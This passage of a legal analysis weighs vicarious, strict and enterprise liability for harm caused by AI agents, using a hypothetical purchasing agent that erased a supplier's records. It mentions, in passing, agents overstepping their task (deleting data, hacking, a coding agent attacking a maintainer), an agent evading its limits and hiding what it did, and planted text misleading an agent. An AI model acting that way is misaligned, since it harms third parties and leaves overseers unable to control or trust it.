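If an agent had a legal duty not to destroy other people's records, deleting them would be an actual breach rather than a hypothetical one, which would remove the main obstacle to vicarious liability. But the duty wouldn't identify the agent's employer, and an agent with no assets can't pay damages, so a legislature would still have to specify which company pays.

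### Frolics without an employee to sue

Yao starts from the relationship between the user and the agent, not the agent's state of mind. If the user sets a goal and the agent chooses how to reach it, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor. A customer generally isn't liable for a contractor's methods, so the user should pay only if they controlled the harmful step or knowingly approved it. Otherwise, the developer or deployer that let the agent take such steps without limits should pay.

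The Davos sponsorship is a case of this kind, because the agent pursued the user's goal by a method that the user hadn't approved.

If the agent replaces the user's goal with another one, Yao treats this as a frolic. The user's liability ends, but the developer becomes strictly liable for a design defect, because it built a system that could change its goal without checking with anyone. To sort the cases, Yao would have courts use the agent's log to look for a goal that a human set, a chain of steps from that goal to the harm, permission for the harmful step, and confirmation before any high-risk act.

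One of Yao's examples shows how hard it can be to decide whether an act fell within an agent's task. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on them after they rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly let it find bugs, propose fixes and write a blog, and hadn't reviewed the post. Writing a blog post was within the task, but attacking the maintainer wasn't. Yao assesses each stage of the incident separately.

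Yao's use of frolic departs from the ordinary doctrine, under which the victim of an employee's frolic can still sue the employee. An agent can't be sued, so the victim would recover nothing unless another rule made someone else pay. Yao uses product liability for this, but as the previous sections explained, it may not cover a business that has lost only data or money. It is also harder to apply to an agent that a company built for its own use and never sold.

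The contractor analogy also has a drawback. A user who checks every step may be more exposed to liability than one who gives a single instruction and leaves the agent unsupervised, because the first user has more control. Yao partly avoids this by treating a user who knowingly gives an agent blanket authority as possibly at fault.

Yao's method, like Operational Agency, depends on the log. But if the log is missing, Yao says a court could draw an adverse inference against the party that controlled the logging, or shift the burden of proof to it. In the erased-records case, that party would probably be the deployer.

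### Bills and proposals that target the company

Congress could avoid the problem of the agent's intent by punishing the company for its own conduct. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had introduced the bill, but in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, LaCasse described only plans to introduce it.

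According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. An agent's operator would face criminal and civil liability if the operator knew the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to use reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy has said executives might go to prison.

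The bill makes the operator liable because of what it knew and the developer liable because its safeguards were inadequate. This isn't vicarious liability, even though the senators talk about making companies answer for their agents. A company with reasonable safeguards could avoid liability under the bill even if its agent hacked a bank.

The standard for developers also seems to have changed. Two days before the announcement, Hawley planned to make AI firms liable for reckless design, according to Roll Call. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. Failing to use reasonable safeguards is closer to ordinary negligence, so it should be easier to prove. Liability is much harder to prove against an operator, and a deployer that never looked into what its agent might do could argue that it didn't know.

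Ohm's proposal would do more for victims. LaCasse reports that Ohm suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the Act for damage and losses if an AI agent commits a cyberattack. If consumers did not have to prove that a human intended the attack, this would come close to vicarious liability. But Congress would have to define a cyberattack by an agent without referring to the agent's intent, or adopt a substitute such as functional intent.

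Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for three changes to make AI companies answer for the conduct of their systems and for catastrophic risks. Making companies answer for conduct would address the gap that Weil described, since a company could no longer escape by pointing out that nobody there had intended the crime. (Weil's ideas about catastrophic risk belong with strict liability.)

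### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence instead

Ramakrishnan co-wrote the article on law-following AI but, for reasons other than intent, doesn't want vicarious liability to be the main rule for AI developers. Ramakrishnan thinks an agent that can pursue goals can have an intention in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious. If an agent hires a hitman, a court can easily say that it did what would be an intentional wrong if a human did it.

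Negligence is harder to judge because a model may produce a medical diagnosis without any reasoning that a court could call careful or careless. The court could compare the model's error rate with that of human doctors, but this stops working once most competent doctors rely on the same model. Their error rate is then largely the model's own, so the model can never fall below the standard they set.

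A general-purpose agent may have no sensible comparison. If an AI system that runs a house malfunctions and the house burns down, no human job has a known rate of house fires to compare it with. A court could compare the system with other agents, but it would have to decide whether they need the same model, tools or tasks. An AI purchasing agent is easier to compare because human clerks do similar work, at least while companies still employ them.

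Ramakrishnan also thinks judging the model distracts from what the developer did. Suppose a user asks a model whether a mushroom is edible, and the model wrongly says yes. If it made up the answer, a court might compare the model to a professional who invents facts. If it took the answer from a database the developer supplied, the model may have behaved reasonably. The developer could have been just as careless in both cases, but would be vicariously liable only in the first.

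The same focus could distort how developers spend money on safety. A developer might train a model to refuse suspicious requests for help with hacking, or verify users' identities before giving them access. Vicarious liability for the model's negligence gives the developer a reason to prefer the training, because it makes the model's own behavior look better, even if identity checks would prevent at least as much harm.

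The mushroom example is mainly a reason to keep negligence claims, which victims could bring alongside vicarious liability claims. Ramakrishnan accepts this but points out that developers would still have an incentive to choose the wrong safety measure. How much this matters depends on how often developers must choose between the two kinds of precaution, since a developer that can afford both may use both.

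Vicarious liability also leaves gaps. Ramakrishnan imagines an agent that is supposed to buy party supplies but defrauds a stranger in an unrelated transaction. Treating the fraud as part of the agent's job would stretch existing doctrine a long way. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download is even harder to hold liable. Ramakrishnan argues that once the model is on someone else's computer, it no longer acts for the developer, just as a young person trained by a charity doesn't act for the charity in a later job.

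However, Ramakrishnan sees one advantage in the rule. It could cover purely financial losses that negligence law leaves out. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants who had carelessly audited a company's books owed nothing in negligence to a lender who had relied on the audit. If an AI agent defrauds someone, the developer can invoke the same principle against a negligence claim. But a court that treated the agent's fraud like an employee's fraud could make the developer pay.

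The same is true if a shop's security agent locks an innocent customer inside, because most courts allow claims for false imprisonment only when it is intentional. Ramakrishnan still prefers to fill these gaps by extending negligence, partly because vicarious liability doesn't reach companies that nobody would call the agent's employer. These could include a testing firm that missed obvious signs that a model commits fraud, or a data supplier that caused the problem.

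### The rule applied to the erased records

If the court in the erased-records case treated the deployer as the agent's employer and judged the agent as it would a human clerk, it would probably find that wiping the supplier's records was negligent. The deletion might also be conversion, which means taking or destroying someone else's property. In *Thyroff v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance* (2007), New York's highest court held that conversion can extend to electronic records. A conversion claim would help if the court refused to award the supplier negligence damages for its financial loss.

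The supplier must still show that the deletion was within the scope of the agent's work. The table applies the purpose test to each explanation. For illustration, it splits the 30% chance that neither the user nor the deployer gave the order into two equal parts.

| What led to the deletion | Likelihood | Does the deployer pay under the purpose test? |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked for it | 40% | Yes, if carrying out users' requests is the deployer's business |
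| Someone at the deployer asked for it | 30% | Yes, unless that person was pursuing a private grudge |
| The agent was trying to complete the purchase, or planted text misled it | 15% | Yes, because a clerk who made the same mistake would have meant to serve the employer |
| The agent was doing something unrelated to the purchase | 15% | No, because this is a frolic |

If someone at the deployer gave the order, the supplier doesn't need a new rule for AI, because that person is a human employee whose wrong falls under ordinary vicarious liability. Leaving private grudges aside, the deployer is liable under the first three explanations, which together are 85% likely. The supplier can therefore win without proving which one is true, even though no single explanation would have been enough on its own.

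This result depends heavily on how the court classifies the user's request. The deployer will argue that a user who asks a purchasing agent to destroy records is pursuing a private aim unrelated to purchasing. If the court agrees, the explanations under which the deployer pays add up to only 45%, and the supplier bears the million-dollar loss. *Bushey* would make the result more predictable. If wrongful deletions are a characteristic risk of letting purchasing agents into suppliers' systems, the deployer pays under all four explanations, so the missing part of the log hardly matters.

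The deployer could have to pay even if it did nothing wrong, like an employer whose carefully chosen driver causes a crash. But the employer knows roughly how human drivers go wrong, whereas a deployer may have little idea what its agent might do.

The user doesn't fit the role of employer well. Giving an agent one routine task is more like hiring a contractor than employing a clerk, and under Yao's control test the user wouldn't have to pay unless they had approved the deletion. On the evidence, there is only a 40% chance that they asked for it. If every user counted as an employer, this one would owe $1,000,000 for a routine request, which is more than most individuals could pay.

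The case against the developer is stronger if it runs the model on its own servers and controls updates. Like the harbor authority with its crane driver, the developer would have provided the "worker" and kept some control over how it worked. The developer would answer that it had no part in the purchase and didn't choose the agent's permissions. A court that followed *Viasystems* could hold both companies liable. The supplier could then collect the full million from either one, and if the two companies split the cost equally, each would end up paying $500,000.

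If the deployer had instead downloaded an open model and run it on its own machines, the developer would probably owe nothing under this rule. The supplier's compensation would then depend on whether the deployer had a million dollars or insurance that covered the loss.

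## Strict liability: paying for harm despite reasonable care

A contractor who blasts rock with dynamite has to pay if a stone goes through a neighbor's roof, even if the contractor followed every safety rule. This is strict liability, which makes defendants pay for harm they cause even if they took reasonable care. It doesn't require anyone to have done anything wrong, whereas vicarious liability can make a careful business pay only if a court finds that an employee, or an AI agent the court treats like one, did something wrong.

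The idea of strict liability for AI companies gained support in the United States in the fall of 2026, according to Kahn's *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (2026). The Next Web's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear, Bloomberg says* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that the creators of AI should be "liable for what they build and generate". Although that sounds like strict liability, Bessent and the former White House AI czar David Sacks want to rely on existing liability laws, according to Eastland, and those laws impose strict liability mainly for abnormally dangerous activities and defective products. An agent that erases a company's records may not fit either category.

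### Abnormally dangerous activities

The first category goes back to an English case, *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868). John Rylands, a mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site and didn't seal them properly. When the reservoir filled, water burst through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands hadn't known about the shafts and hadn't been careless himself. He still had to pay, because someone who collects a dangerous thing on their land "must keep it in at his peril". The House of Lords limited the rule to unusual uses of land, so it wouldn't cover an ordinary water pipe.

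American courts turned the rule into one about activities. Under section 20 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. Blasting is the standard example. Driving is also dangerous, but it doesn't qualify because almost everyone does it.

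In one American case, missing proof was a reason for strict liability. In *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972), a trailer full of gasoline broke loose from a truck and spilled onto the road below. Seventeen-year-old Carol House drove into the gasoline, which exploded and killed her. The Washington Supreme Court held the trucking side strictly liable, partly because a gasoline explosion is likely to destroy the evidence a victim would need to prove negligence. Requiring that proof would let people escape liability because their activity was so dangerous.

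Gaps in an AI agent's log are somewhat different, because they usually result from somebody's choice or neglect. But if the agent deleted its own log along with the supplier's records, the supplier could fairly compare its position to that of House's family.

*Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990) shows how reluctant judges can be to extend strict liability. A railroad car leaked a toxic chemical, acrylonitrile, in a Chicago suburb, and the railroad wanted the company that had shipped it to pay for the cleanup. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the shipper strictly liable. He reasoned that negligence law was adequate because careful maintenance of the car could have prevented the leak and nothing suggested that the evidence had disappeared. He also held that abnormal danger is a property of activities, not substances, so a manufacturer isn't engaged in an abnormally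 dangerous activity merely because its product becomes dangerous in somebody else's hands.

That last point would help AI developers, who could argue that they only make the model and that any dangerous activity begins when a deployer connects it to bank accounts or a supplier's computers.

### Does frontier AI meet the test?

The Future of Life Institute would have legislatures apply strict liability to frontier AI, meaning the most powerful general-purpose models. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), it compares frontier AI with blasting, storing explosives and handling toxic chemicals, and argues that a high degree of risk remains even with safeguards in place. Porcaro takes a similar view of advanced AI.

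A court applying section 20 without new legislation would probably look first at the size of the remaining risk. Even a small chance that a model could help someone make a biological weapon might count as highly significant. By contrast, precautions in the erased-records case cut the expected loss from the purchasing agent to $2,000 a year, and none of that loss is bodily injury.

The phrase "everyone involved" makes the condition harder to satisfy. If deployers could prevent most accidents by withholding deletion rights, reasonable care would remove most of the risk, and Posner's reasoning about the leaking railroad car would apply.

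Common usage is also a problem. Only a few companies train frontier models, which suggests that the activity is uncommon. But the Restatement's commentary treats gas mains and electric lines as common because they run through whole communities, even if one company operates them all. Eastland reports that Wall Street firms, retailers and airlines are using AI agents in more and more of their operations. A court could therefore decide that training a frontier model is uncommon but running an agent is common, or that both are common.

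Even if frontier AI did qualify as abnormally dangerous, strict liability would cover only the kind of harm that makes it so. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened a mink on a farm about two miles away, and the mink killed its young. The Washington Supreme Court refused to apply strict liability, since what people consider dangerous about blasting is flying debris and shock waves, not the risk of frightening animals. A developer could argue similarly in the supplier's case that if frontier AI is abnormally dangerous because it might cause mass casualties, strict liability does not cover a deleted order history.

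Courts have also disagreed about whether strict liability covers harm triggered by a stranger, which matters when someone plants instructions for an AI agent to find. In *Rickards v. Lothian* (1913), somebody plugged a washbasin and left the tap running, and the water ruined a tenant's stock on a lower floor. The Privy Council, which heard the final appeal from Australia, held that the building's occupier was not liable for a stranger's malicious act. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up a store of explosives to hide their theft, and the Alaska Supreme Court held that the owners of the explosives still had to pay for the damage.

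The Alaska approach suits prompt injection better, at least where the activity is dangerous enough for strict liability to apply, because planting text is a familiar way to misuse an agent, much as theft is a familiar risk of storing explosives.

### Defective products

The second category developed a century later. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a piece of wood flew out of a power tool and hit Greenman in the forehead. The California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is strictly liable if it sells a product with a defect that injures someone. A few years later, the court extended this protection to bystanders. The supplier in the erased-records case can therefore bring a product claim even though it never bought the agent.

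The supplier has to prove a defect, and American law recognizes three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, like a crack in a soda bottle when it leaves the factory. The seller is liable for it however careful the factory was. A design defect affects every unit because the design itself is unsafe. A warning defect is a missing instruction or warning that would have made the product reasonably safe.

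Manufacturing defects are the only product defects for which liability is plainly strict, and they will be rare in AI agents. Every customer of a given model normally receives an identical copy, without the variation between units that produces a cracked bottle. A corrupted file or a server that loaded the wrong version might qualify. A victim could also argue that a model departs from its intended design when it breaks the developer's published rules for its behavior. The developer would answer that the rules describe what it hoped training would achieve, and that it shipped the model it meant to ship.

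Most claims will therefore concern design, and these tend to become arguments about reasonable care. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The supplier might propose a purchasing agent that asks a person to approve every deletion. The developer would reply that customers want an agent that tidies up old orders without interrupting them. The court has to compare the extra safety with the cost and inconvenience, much as it would in a negligence case.

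Strict liability still differs from negligence. The court judges the product rather than the people who made it, so the victim needn't show which engineer ignored which test result. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the victim shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The victim can instead show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This works best when everyday experience tells people what to expect, and few people yet have much experience of purchasing agents.

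Warnings give the supplier very little protection. The developer may have told the deployer never to give the agent deletion rights, and that would help the developer in a dispute with the deployer. But the supplier never saw the warning and couldn't have acted on it.

### Is software a product?

Strict product liability applies only if the court accepts that the agent is a product. The Restatement's definition covers tangible goods and other things that people distribute and use in a similar enough way. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in the book were not a product, but suggested that software might be different when it fails to do what it was designed to do.

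*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known decision on AI. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide following long conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the court accepted that the app could be a product because the claims concerned alleged defects in its design, such as the lack of a proper age check, and not the ideas it expressed. Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as an alleged supplier of a component.

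Design should be easier to distinguish from expression in agents than in chatbots, because deleting a file doesn't express an idea. The claim against Google is also relevant to agents, since a developer's model is often one component of an agent that a deployer has assembled. But *Garcia* was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed it. A developer can still argue that an agent running on its own servers is a service rather than a product.

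Legislation could end that argument. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a companion to its strict liability bill, would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It would also allow joint and several liability across the AI value chain, so a victim could collect full damages from one company, which would then have to seek the other companies' shares from them.

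### What the victim no longer has to prove, and what remains

Neither category requires proof that anyone authorized the agent's act. In the erased-records case, it would not matter whether the user, someone at the deployer, or nobody asked for the deletion. The supplier would also not have to argue about which precautions a careful company would have taken.

The supplier still has to prove causation, but how hard this is depends on what it must show caused the harm. In negligence, the supplier must show that the records would have survived if the defendant had taken a particular precaution. Under strict liability for a dangerous activity, it only has to show that they would have survived if the activity had not taken place, which is simple if the surviving entries trace the deletion to the purchasing agent. Product liability falls in between, because the supplier has to link the deletion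 to a defect in the product, not just to the product. The developer would not be liable if an agent with no defect carried out the user's clear request.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, disputes the view of many scholars that AI's opacity and unpredictability make causation too hard to prove under current law, and attributes that view to a habit of treating AI as uniquely disruptive. Herbosch seems right about dangerous activities, since a court can know that an agent deleted a file without knowing why. The argument seems less convincing when someone has to prove a design defect from an incomplete log.

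The supplier must also sue the right company. Strict liability does not help if nobody can trace the agent, and strict product liability normally applies only to businesses that sell or distribute the product. A deployer that built an agent for its own use has not sold anything, so the supplier would have to sue the developer, whose model may have had no defect.

### Losses that are only financial

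The supplier's largest obstacle is that American courts generally refuse to award product liability damages for a purely financial loss. In the leading case, *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), turbines on several supertankers broke down and damaged only themselves. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the manufacturer owed nothing in negligence or strict liability. The companies that had chartered the ships could have bargained for a better warranty, so the loss was a matter for contract law.

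A related rule stops strangers to the defendant from recovering purely financial losses. After a gas storage well leaked for months near Los Angeles, local businesses sued for the customers they had lost while residents moved away. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the Supreme Court of California rejected their claims, partly because it saw no sensible way to limit who could sue. If those businesses could recover, their suppliers might sue too.

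Neither reason applies very well to erased records. The supplier has a contract with the deployer but none with the developer, so it could not have negotiated a warranty from the developer. The supplier is also the direct victim of the deletion, so a court could make an exception without inviting claims from the many businesses affected only indirectly.

The supplier can also argue that its records were property and that the agent destroyed them. Owners can recover for damage to property other than the defective product, and for the financial losses that follow. In insurance disputes, American judges have disagreed about how to treat data. In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a federal court in Arizona treated the loss of programming information from computers after a power outage as physical damage. In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), a federal appeals court held that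 data and software were not tangible property. Both courts were interpreting insurance policies, so neither decision settles what "property" means in product liability.

Suppose $300,000 of the supplier's $1,000,000 loss is the cost of rebuilding the records and the other $700,000 is lost sales. If the court treats the records as property, the supplier can claim for both. If it doesn't, the supplier gets nothing, even after proving that the agent was defective. If the deletion had also shut down a freezer and spoiled $50,000 of stock, the supplier could still claim for the stock, but probably not for the rest.

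The abnormally dangerous category has a similar limit, because section 20 applies to physical harm. The supplier could argue for Ramakrishnan's proposed extension of negligence to economic injuries, but then it would have to prove carelessness again.

### Three American proposals

Legislators could remove these obstacles with a new rule. Two recent American proposals would make developers pay even if they had taken reasonable care. The AI LEAD Act includes a claim of that kind alongside claims that depend on reasonableness.

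| | Future of Life Institute model bill | Draft CLAIM Act | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A frontier model causes a catastrophe | A developer's AI agent causes harm | A defect, a missing warning or a broken express warranty |
| Who pays | Frontier developers that contributed to the model | The developer | The developer, and sometimes the deployer |
| Covered harm | Mass casualties, disrupted infrastructure or more than $1 billion in property damage | Harm to others, including third parties | Includes financial injury |
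| Defenses | Neither care nor the model's autonomy is a defense, but a developer whose contribution was too remote escapes | Reasonable care is not a defense | The developer can contest the defect, and a deployer can seek dismissal if the developer is available and solvent |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures. It would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, so courts would no longer have to apply section 20's two conditions. The bill covers companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run, though each state would confirm the exact figure. One of its stated purposes is to give victims a remedy without requiring them to prove negligence, defect or "absence of human control". The institute justifies this by arguing that the evidence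 about design, training and safety choices is inaccessible outside a few laboratories.

Every frontier developer that contributed to the harmful model would be jointly and severally liable. A developer that paid could then recover from the others in proportion to their contributions to the harm. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download would remain liable for five years, but only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes. Developers could not use contracts to make customers pay their damages, and arbitration clauses in terms of service could not take away victims' claims.

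The harm must meet one of four thresholds, though: 100 deaths, 500 people with substantial injuries or illnesses, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage over twelve months. Deaths and injuries can add up over a year across all of one developer's models, so nine unconnected deaths a month would be enough. But the families of the first victims wouldn't know for most of that year whether strict liability applied to their cases.

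The supplier's $1 million loss is a thousandth of the bill's $1 billion property threshold. In the first Bayes calculation, 100,000 deployments caused 380 harmful incidents a year, which would total $380 million at $1 million each. Even if losses from separate deletions could be combined and records counted as property, it would take about 263,000 such deployments to reach the threshold, and no victim would be covered until then. The bill also exempts deployers and users, though they could still face claims under other laws.

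Representative Lori Trahan's draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, announced on October 7, 2026 (Targeted News Service), is aimed much more directly at agents. According to The Next Web, it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The supplier is a third party, so such a rule would suit it well, provided that "harm" includes lost data and lost sales.

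The AI LEAD Act stays closer to ordinary product liability. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces part of the Act to a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, an organization of conservative state legislators and businesses. The Act's design claim depends on a reasonable alternative design, so reasonableness is again in dispute. Its separate strict claim covers defects that make a system unreasonably dangerous when the developer deploys it, even if the developer took all possible care.

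A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act*. The National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) adds that deployers could ask a court to dismiss them from a case if the developer was available and solvent, which would make them a backup source of payment. In the erased-records case, the supplier might lose its claim against the company that chose the agent's permissions and keep only the one against the company that built the model.

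The AI LEAD Act would make it easier to find a defendant by requiring foreign developers to name a representative in the United States who can receive legal papers. The attorney general would keep a public list of these representatives, and a developer that refused to name one could not deploy its system in the country. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, the law would also apply to any lawsuit filed after its enactment, even over earlier harm. Companies would probably object that they had priced their products under different rules.

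It's less clear whether a company could sue under the bill. The section headings in the U.S. Senate text refer to "harm to business or consumer", but the committee's summary lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals as able to sue. An incorporated supplier might have to persuade its state attorney general to bring the case. The bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

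### Weil's case for punitive damages

Holding a developer liable for all the harm it causes does little about a disaster that would bankrupt it. A company with $100 billion can't pay $1 trillion in damages, however strict the rule, and no insurer would cover the difference. The company therefore has too little reason to worry about the largest losses. Weil asks for changes to the law on catastrophic risk to address this problem.

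*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes combining strict liability for advanced AI with punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation. Courts would award them in smaller cases where the harm came from the same kind of failure that could have caused a catastrophe. The developer would thus pay for the risk of a catastrophe in advance, because it could never pay for the harm afterwards.

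Suppose a developer's agents have a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 million a year. The developer can pay only $100 billion, so its own expected payment is $1 million a year, and it can ignore the other $9 million. If its agents also cause three smaller accidents a year that reveal the same danger, punitive damages of $3 million for each would make up the difference.

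The supplier's case might be one of the three. If the agent evaded its limits and then hid what it did, the deletion would be a warning that worse could happen, but if it merely confused two folders, it's hard to see what a jury could learn from the deletion about catastrophes. Without the log, the jury might not know which happened. The supplier would still be compensated under strict liability, but punitive damages would depend on the missing evidence.

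American law also limits such awards. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would have to drop that requirement to reach a careful developer. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court said that few awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. The $3 million in the example is only three times the supplier's loss. But if the yearly chance of disaster were 1 in 1,000, the same arithmetic would give $300 million per accident, or 300 times the loss. The Court also held in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. That rule seems to apply even more strongly to people whom a disaster might have killed but didn't.

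The award also depends on the probability of a disaster, and nobody can say with much confidence whether that is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The first figure makes the award a hundred times larger than the second. Weil can reply that ordinary liability treats the uncollectable part of the risk as zero, which is almost certainly wrong too. That is a good reason to charge something for the risk, but it doesn't help much in setting the amount.

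### Objections to one strict rule for AI

A 2026 article in the *Boston College Law Review* rejects a categorical rule for AI, and the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue for different rules in different settings. This approach is appealing because agents can cause such different harms. A robot that crushes a worker's hand is like any other dangerous machine, and product liability already covers the injury. If an agent books the wrong hotel, contract law can deal with the broken promise to the customer. A model that helps someone make a weapon may belong in the same legal category as explosives. A single strict rule for all three would be too harsh for the hotel booking or too weak for the weapon.

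But applying different rules to different categories requires clear boundaries between them, and a purchasing agent that breaks into a supplier's system fits several categories. It may be a product to its deployer, a service to its user and something like an intruder to the supplier. Each company would have a reason to argue for the category in which it pays nothing, and the supplier would have to pay to litigate that question before a court considered its loss.

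Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defense of negligence, which he describes as the common law's most general and flexible cause of action. Its flexibility is an advantage over a statute such as the model bill, which has to set a computing threshold that could soon be out of date. But under negligence, the supplier again needs the missing evidence of carelessness.

Kahn lists practical worries that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. A developer that has to pay for any harm a travel agency causes with its model may prefer to run the agency itself and control the permissions. A developer that releases an open model for anyone to download can't switch it off or see who is using it, but the model bill would still hold the developer liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

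Strict liability also raises a question of fairness between developers and users. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a research organization, told Eastland that it remains unsettled whether users share legal responsibility for what they instruct models to do. A broad strict liability rule would make developers pay victims without settling that question, but a developer would then have to find the user to seek any contribution.

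That might achieve little in the erased-records case. Suppose 100 suppliers suffer the same loss, and the law makes the developer pay for any harm its agents cause, including financial harm. The developer pays $1,000,000 in all 100 cases. In 40 of them the user asked for the deletion, and in another 30 someone at the deployer did, so in 70 cases the developer is paying for something someone else ordered. To get its money back, it has to prove in each case which of them gave the instruction. Unless it can show that one of them was careless, it fails for the same reason the supplier would have.

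## Enterprise liability: charging the supply chain or the industry

Strict liability for developers doesn't help a victim who can't tell which developer to sue. Enterprise liability can help by charging the loss to the whole supply chain or industry instead of only the person or company that made the mistake.

Lawyers use "enterprise liability" for three separate ideas. The first is that a business should bear the losses typical of its activity. The second is that companies that supply something together should count as a single defendant. The third is that a whole industry should pay when nobody can tell which member was responsible.

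### Losses typical of a business

A bakery that runs ten delivery vans can expect a few accidents a year, however well it trains its drivers. In a 1961 article, the law professor Guido Calabresi argued that prices should reflect such losses. If the price of bread leaves out the injuries the vans cause, people buy more delivered bread than they would if they paid its full cost. Gregory Keating, another law professor, argues that, in fairness, people who benefit from an activity that endangers others should share the cost of the injuries rather than leave it with whoever happened to be hit.

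These arguments can support charging different parties. Suppose the supplier in the erased-records case could have protected itself with a $500 backup. In his later work, Calabresi favors charging whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply, which might be the supplier. On Keating's view, the companies that profit from the agent should still pay, although they could reply that the supplier profits from the agent's orders too.

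In *Hall v. EI Du Pont De Nemours & Co., Inc* (1972), Judge Jack Weinstein explained that while negligence depends on whether particular conduct created an unreasonable risk, enterprise liability covers the kinds of harm a business is likely to cause even when it takes precautions. Courts already reason this way about injuries at work and, as in *Bushey*, about some acts of employees.

The supplier would therefore have to show that erased records are a typical loss from running purchasing agents, but would not have to show who ordered the deletion. It would still be unclear whether the developer or the deployer should pay, because both make money from the agent.

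### Treating linked companies as one defendant

A court could hold both liable instead of choosing between them. *Machines Without Principals* (Vladeck 2014) proposed something similar for driverless cars. In its example, a pedestrian darts in front of a car whose designers have instructed it to avoid hitting people if at all possible, even by steering into a brick wall. The car brakes gently instead and hits her. Every mechanical part worked, and she would struggle to prove that a safer design was available.

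Vladeck would make the car's creators pay without proof of fault, but only when it would be unreasonable to blame the car's manufacture or design. The manufacturer shouldn't necessarily pay alone, because another company may have supplied the sensors or software that failed. Vladeck therefore adapts the common enterprise doctrine, which American courts use against closely related companies that, for example, share offices and mix their funds. The adapted version would require only that the companies had worked toward the common goal of designing, programming and building the car.

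This approach fits driverless cars better than AI agents. A company that makes sensors for a driverless car knows what it is helping to build, but an AI developer may sell access to the same model to a law firm, a game studio and a purchasing service. A court would have to decide whether the developer shares a common purpose with each of them.

The European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies offered a more precise test in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019). The test applies to companies that cooperate, under a contract or something similar, to provide parts of a "commercial and technological unit". If the victim can show that at least one part caused the damage in a way that triggers liability, but not which part, all the companies that might be responsible are jointly and severally liable. A court would decide what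 counts as a unit by considering whether the companies market the parts together, how much the parts depend on each other technically, and how specific or exclusive the combination is.

In the group's example, a burglar breaks into a house and the smart alarm fails to alert the police. One company made the alarm, another made the smart home system, and a third runs the software platform behind it. If the owner can rule out the installer and any outside cause, they can sue all three companies together. The internet provider would normally stay outside the unit, since the equipment works with any provider's connection.

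The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies argued that victims shouldn't be worse off because several companies supply what one company could have supplied. Otherwise, companies might split up a product artificially to obscure who was responsible.

An American appeals court had reasoned similarly in *Dement v. Olin-Mathieson Chemical Corp.* (1960), which Weinstein discusses. An explosive charge injured a worker, and either the blasting cap or the dynamite might have been the cause. One manufacturer objected that it had controlled only its own component. The court rejected this "musical chairs argument" because the companies had made the components to be used together.

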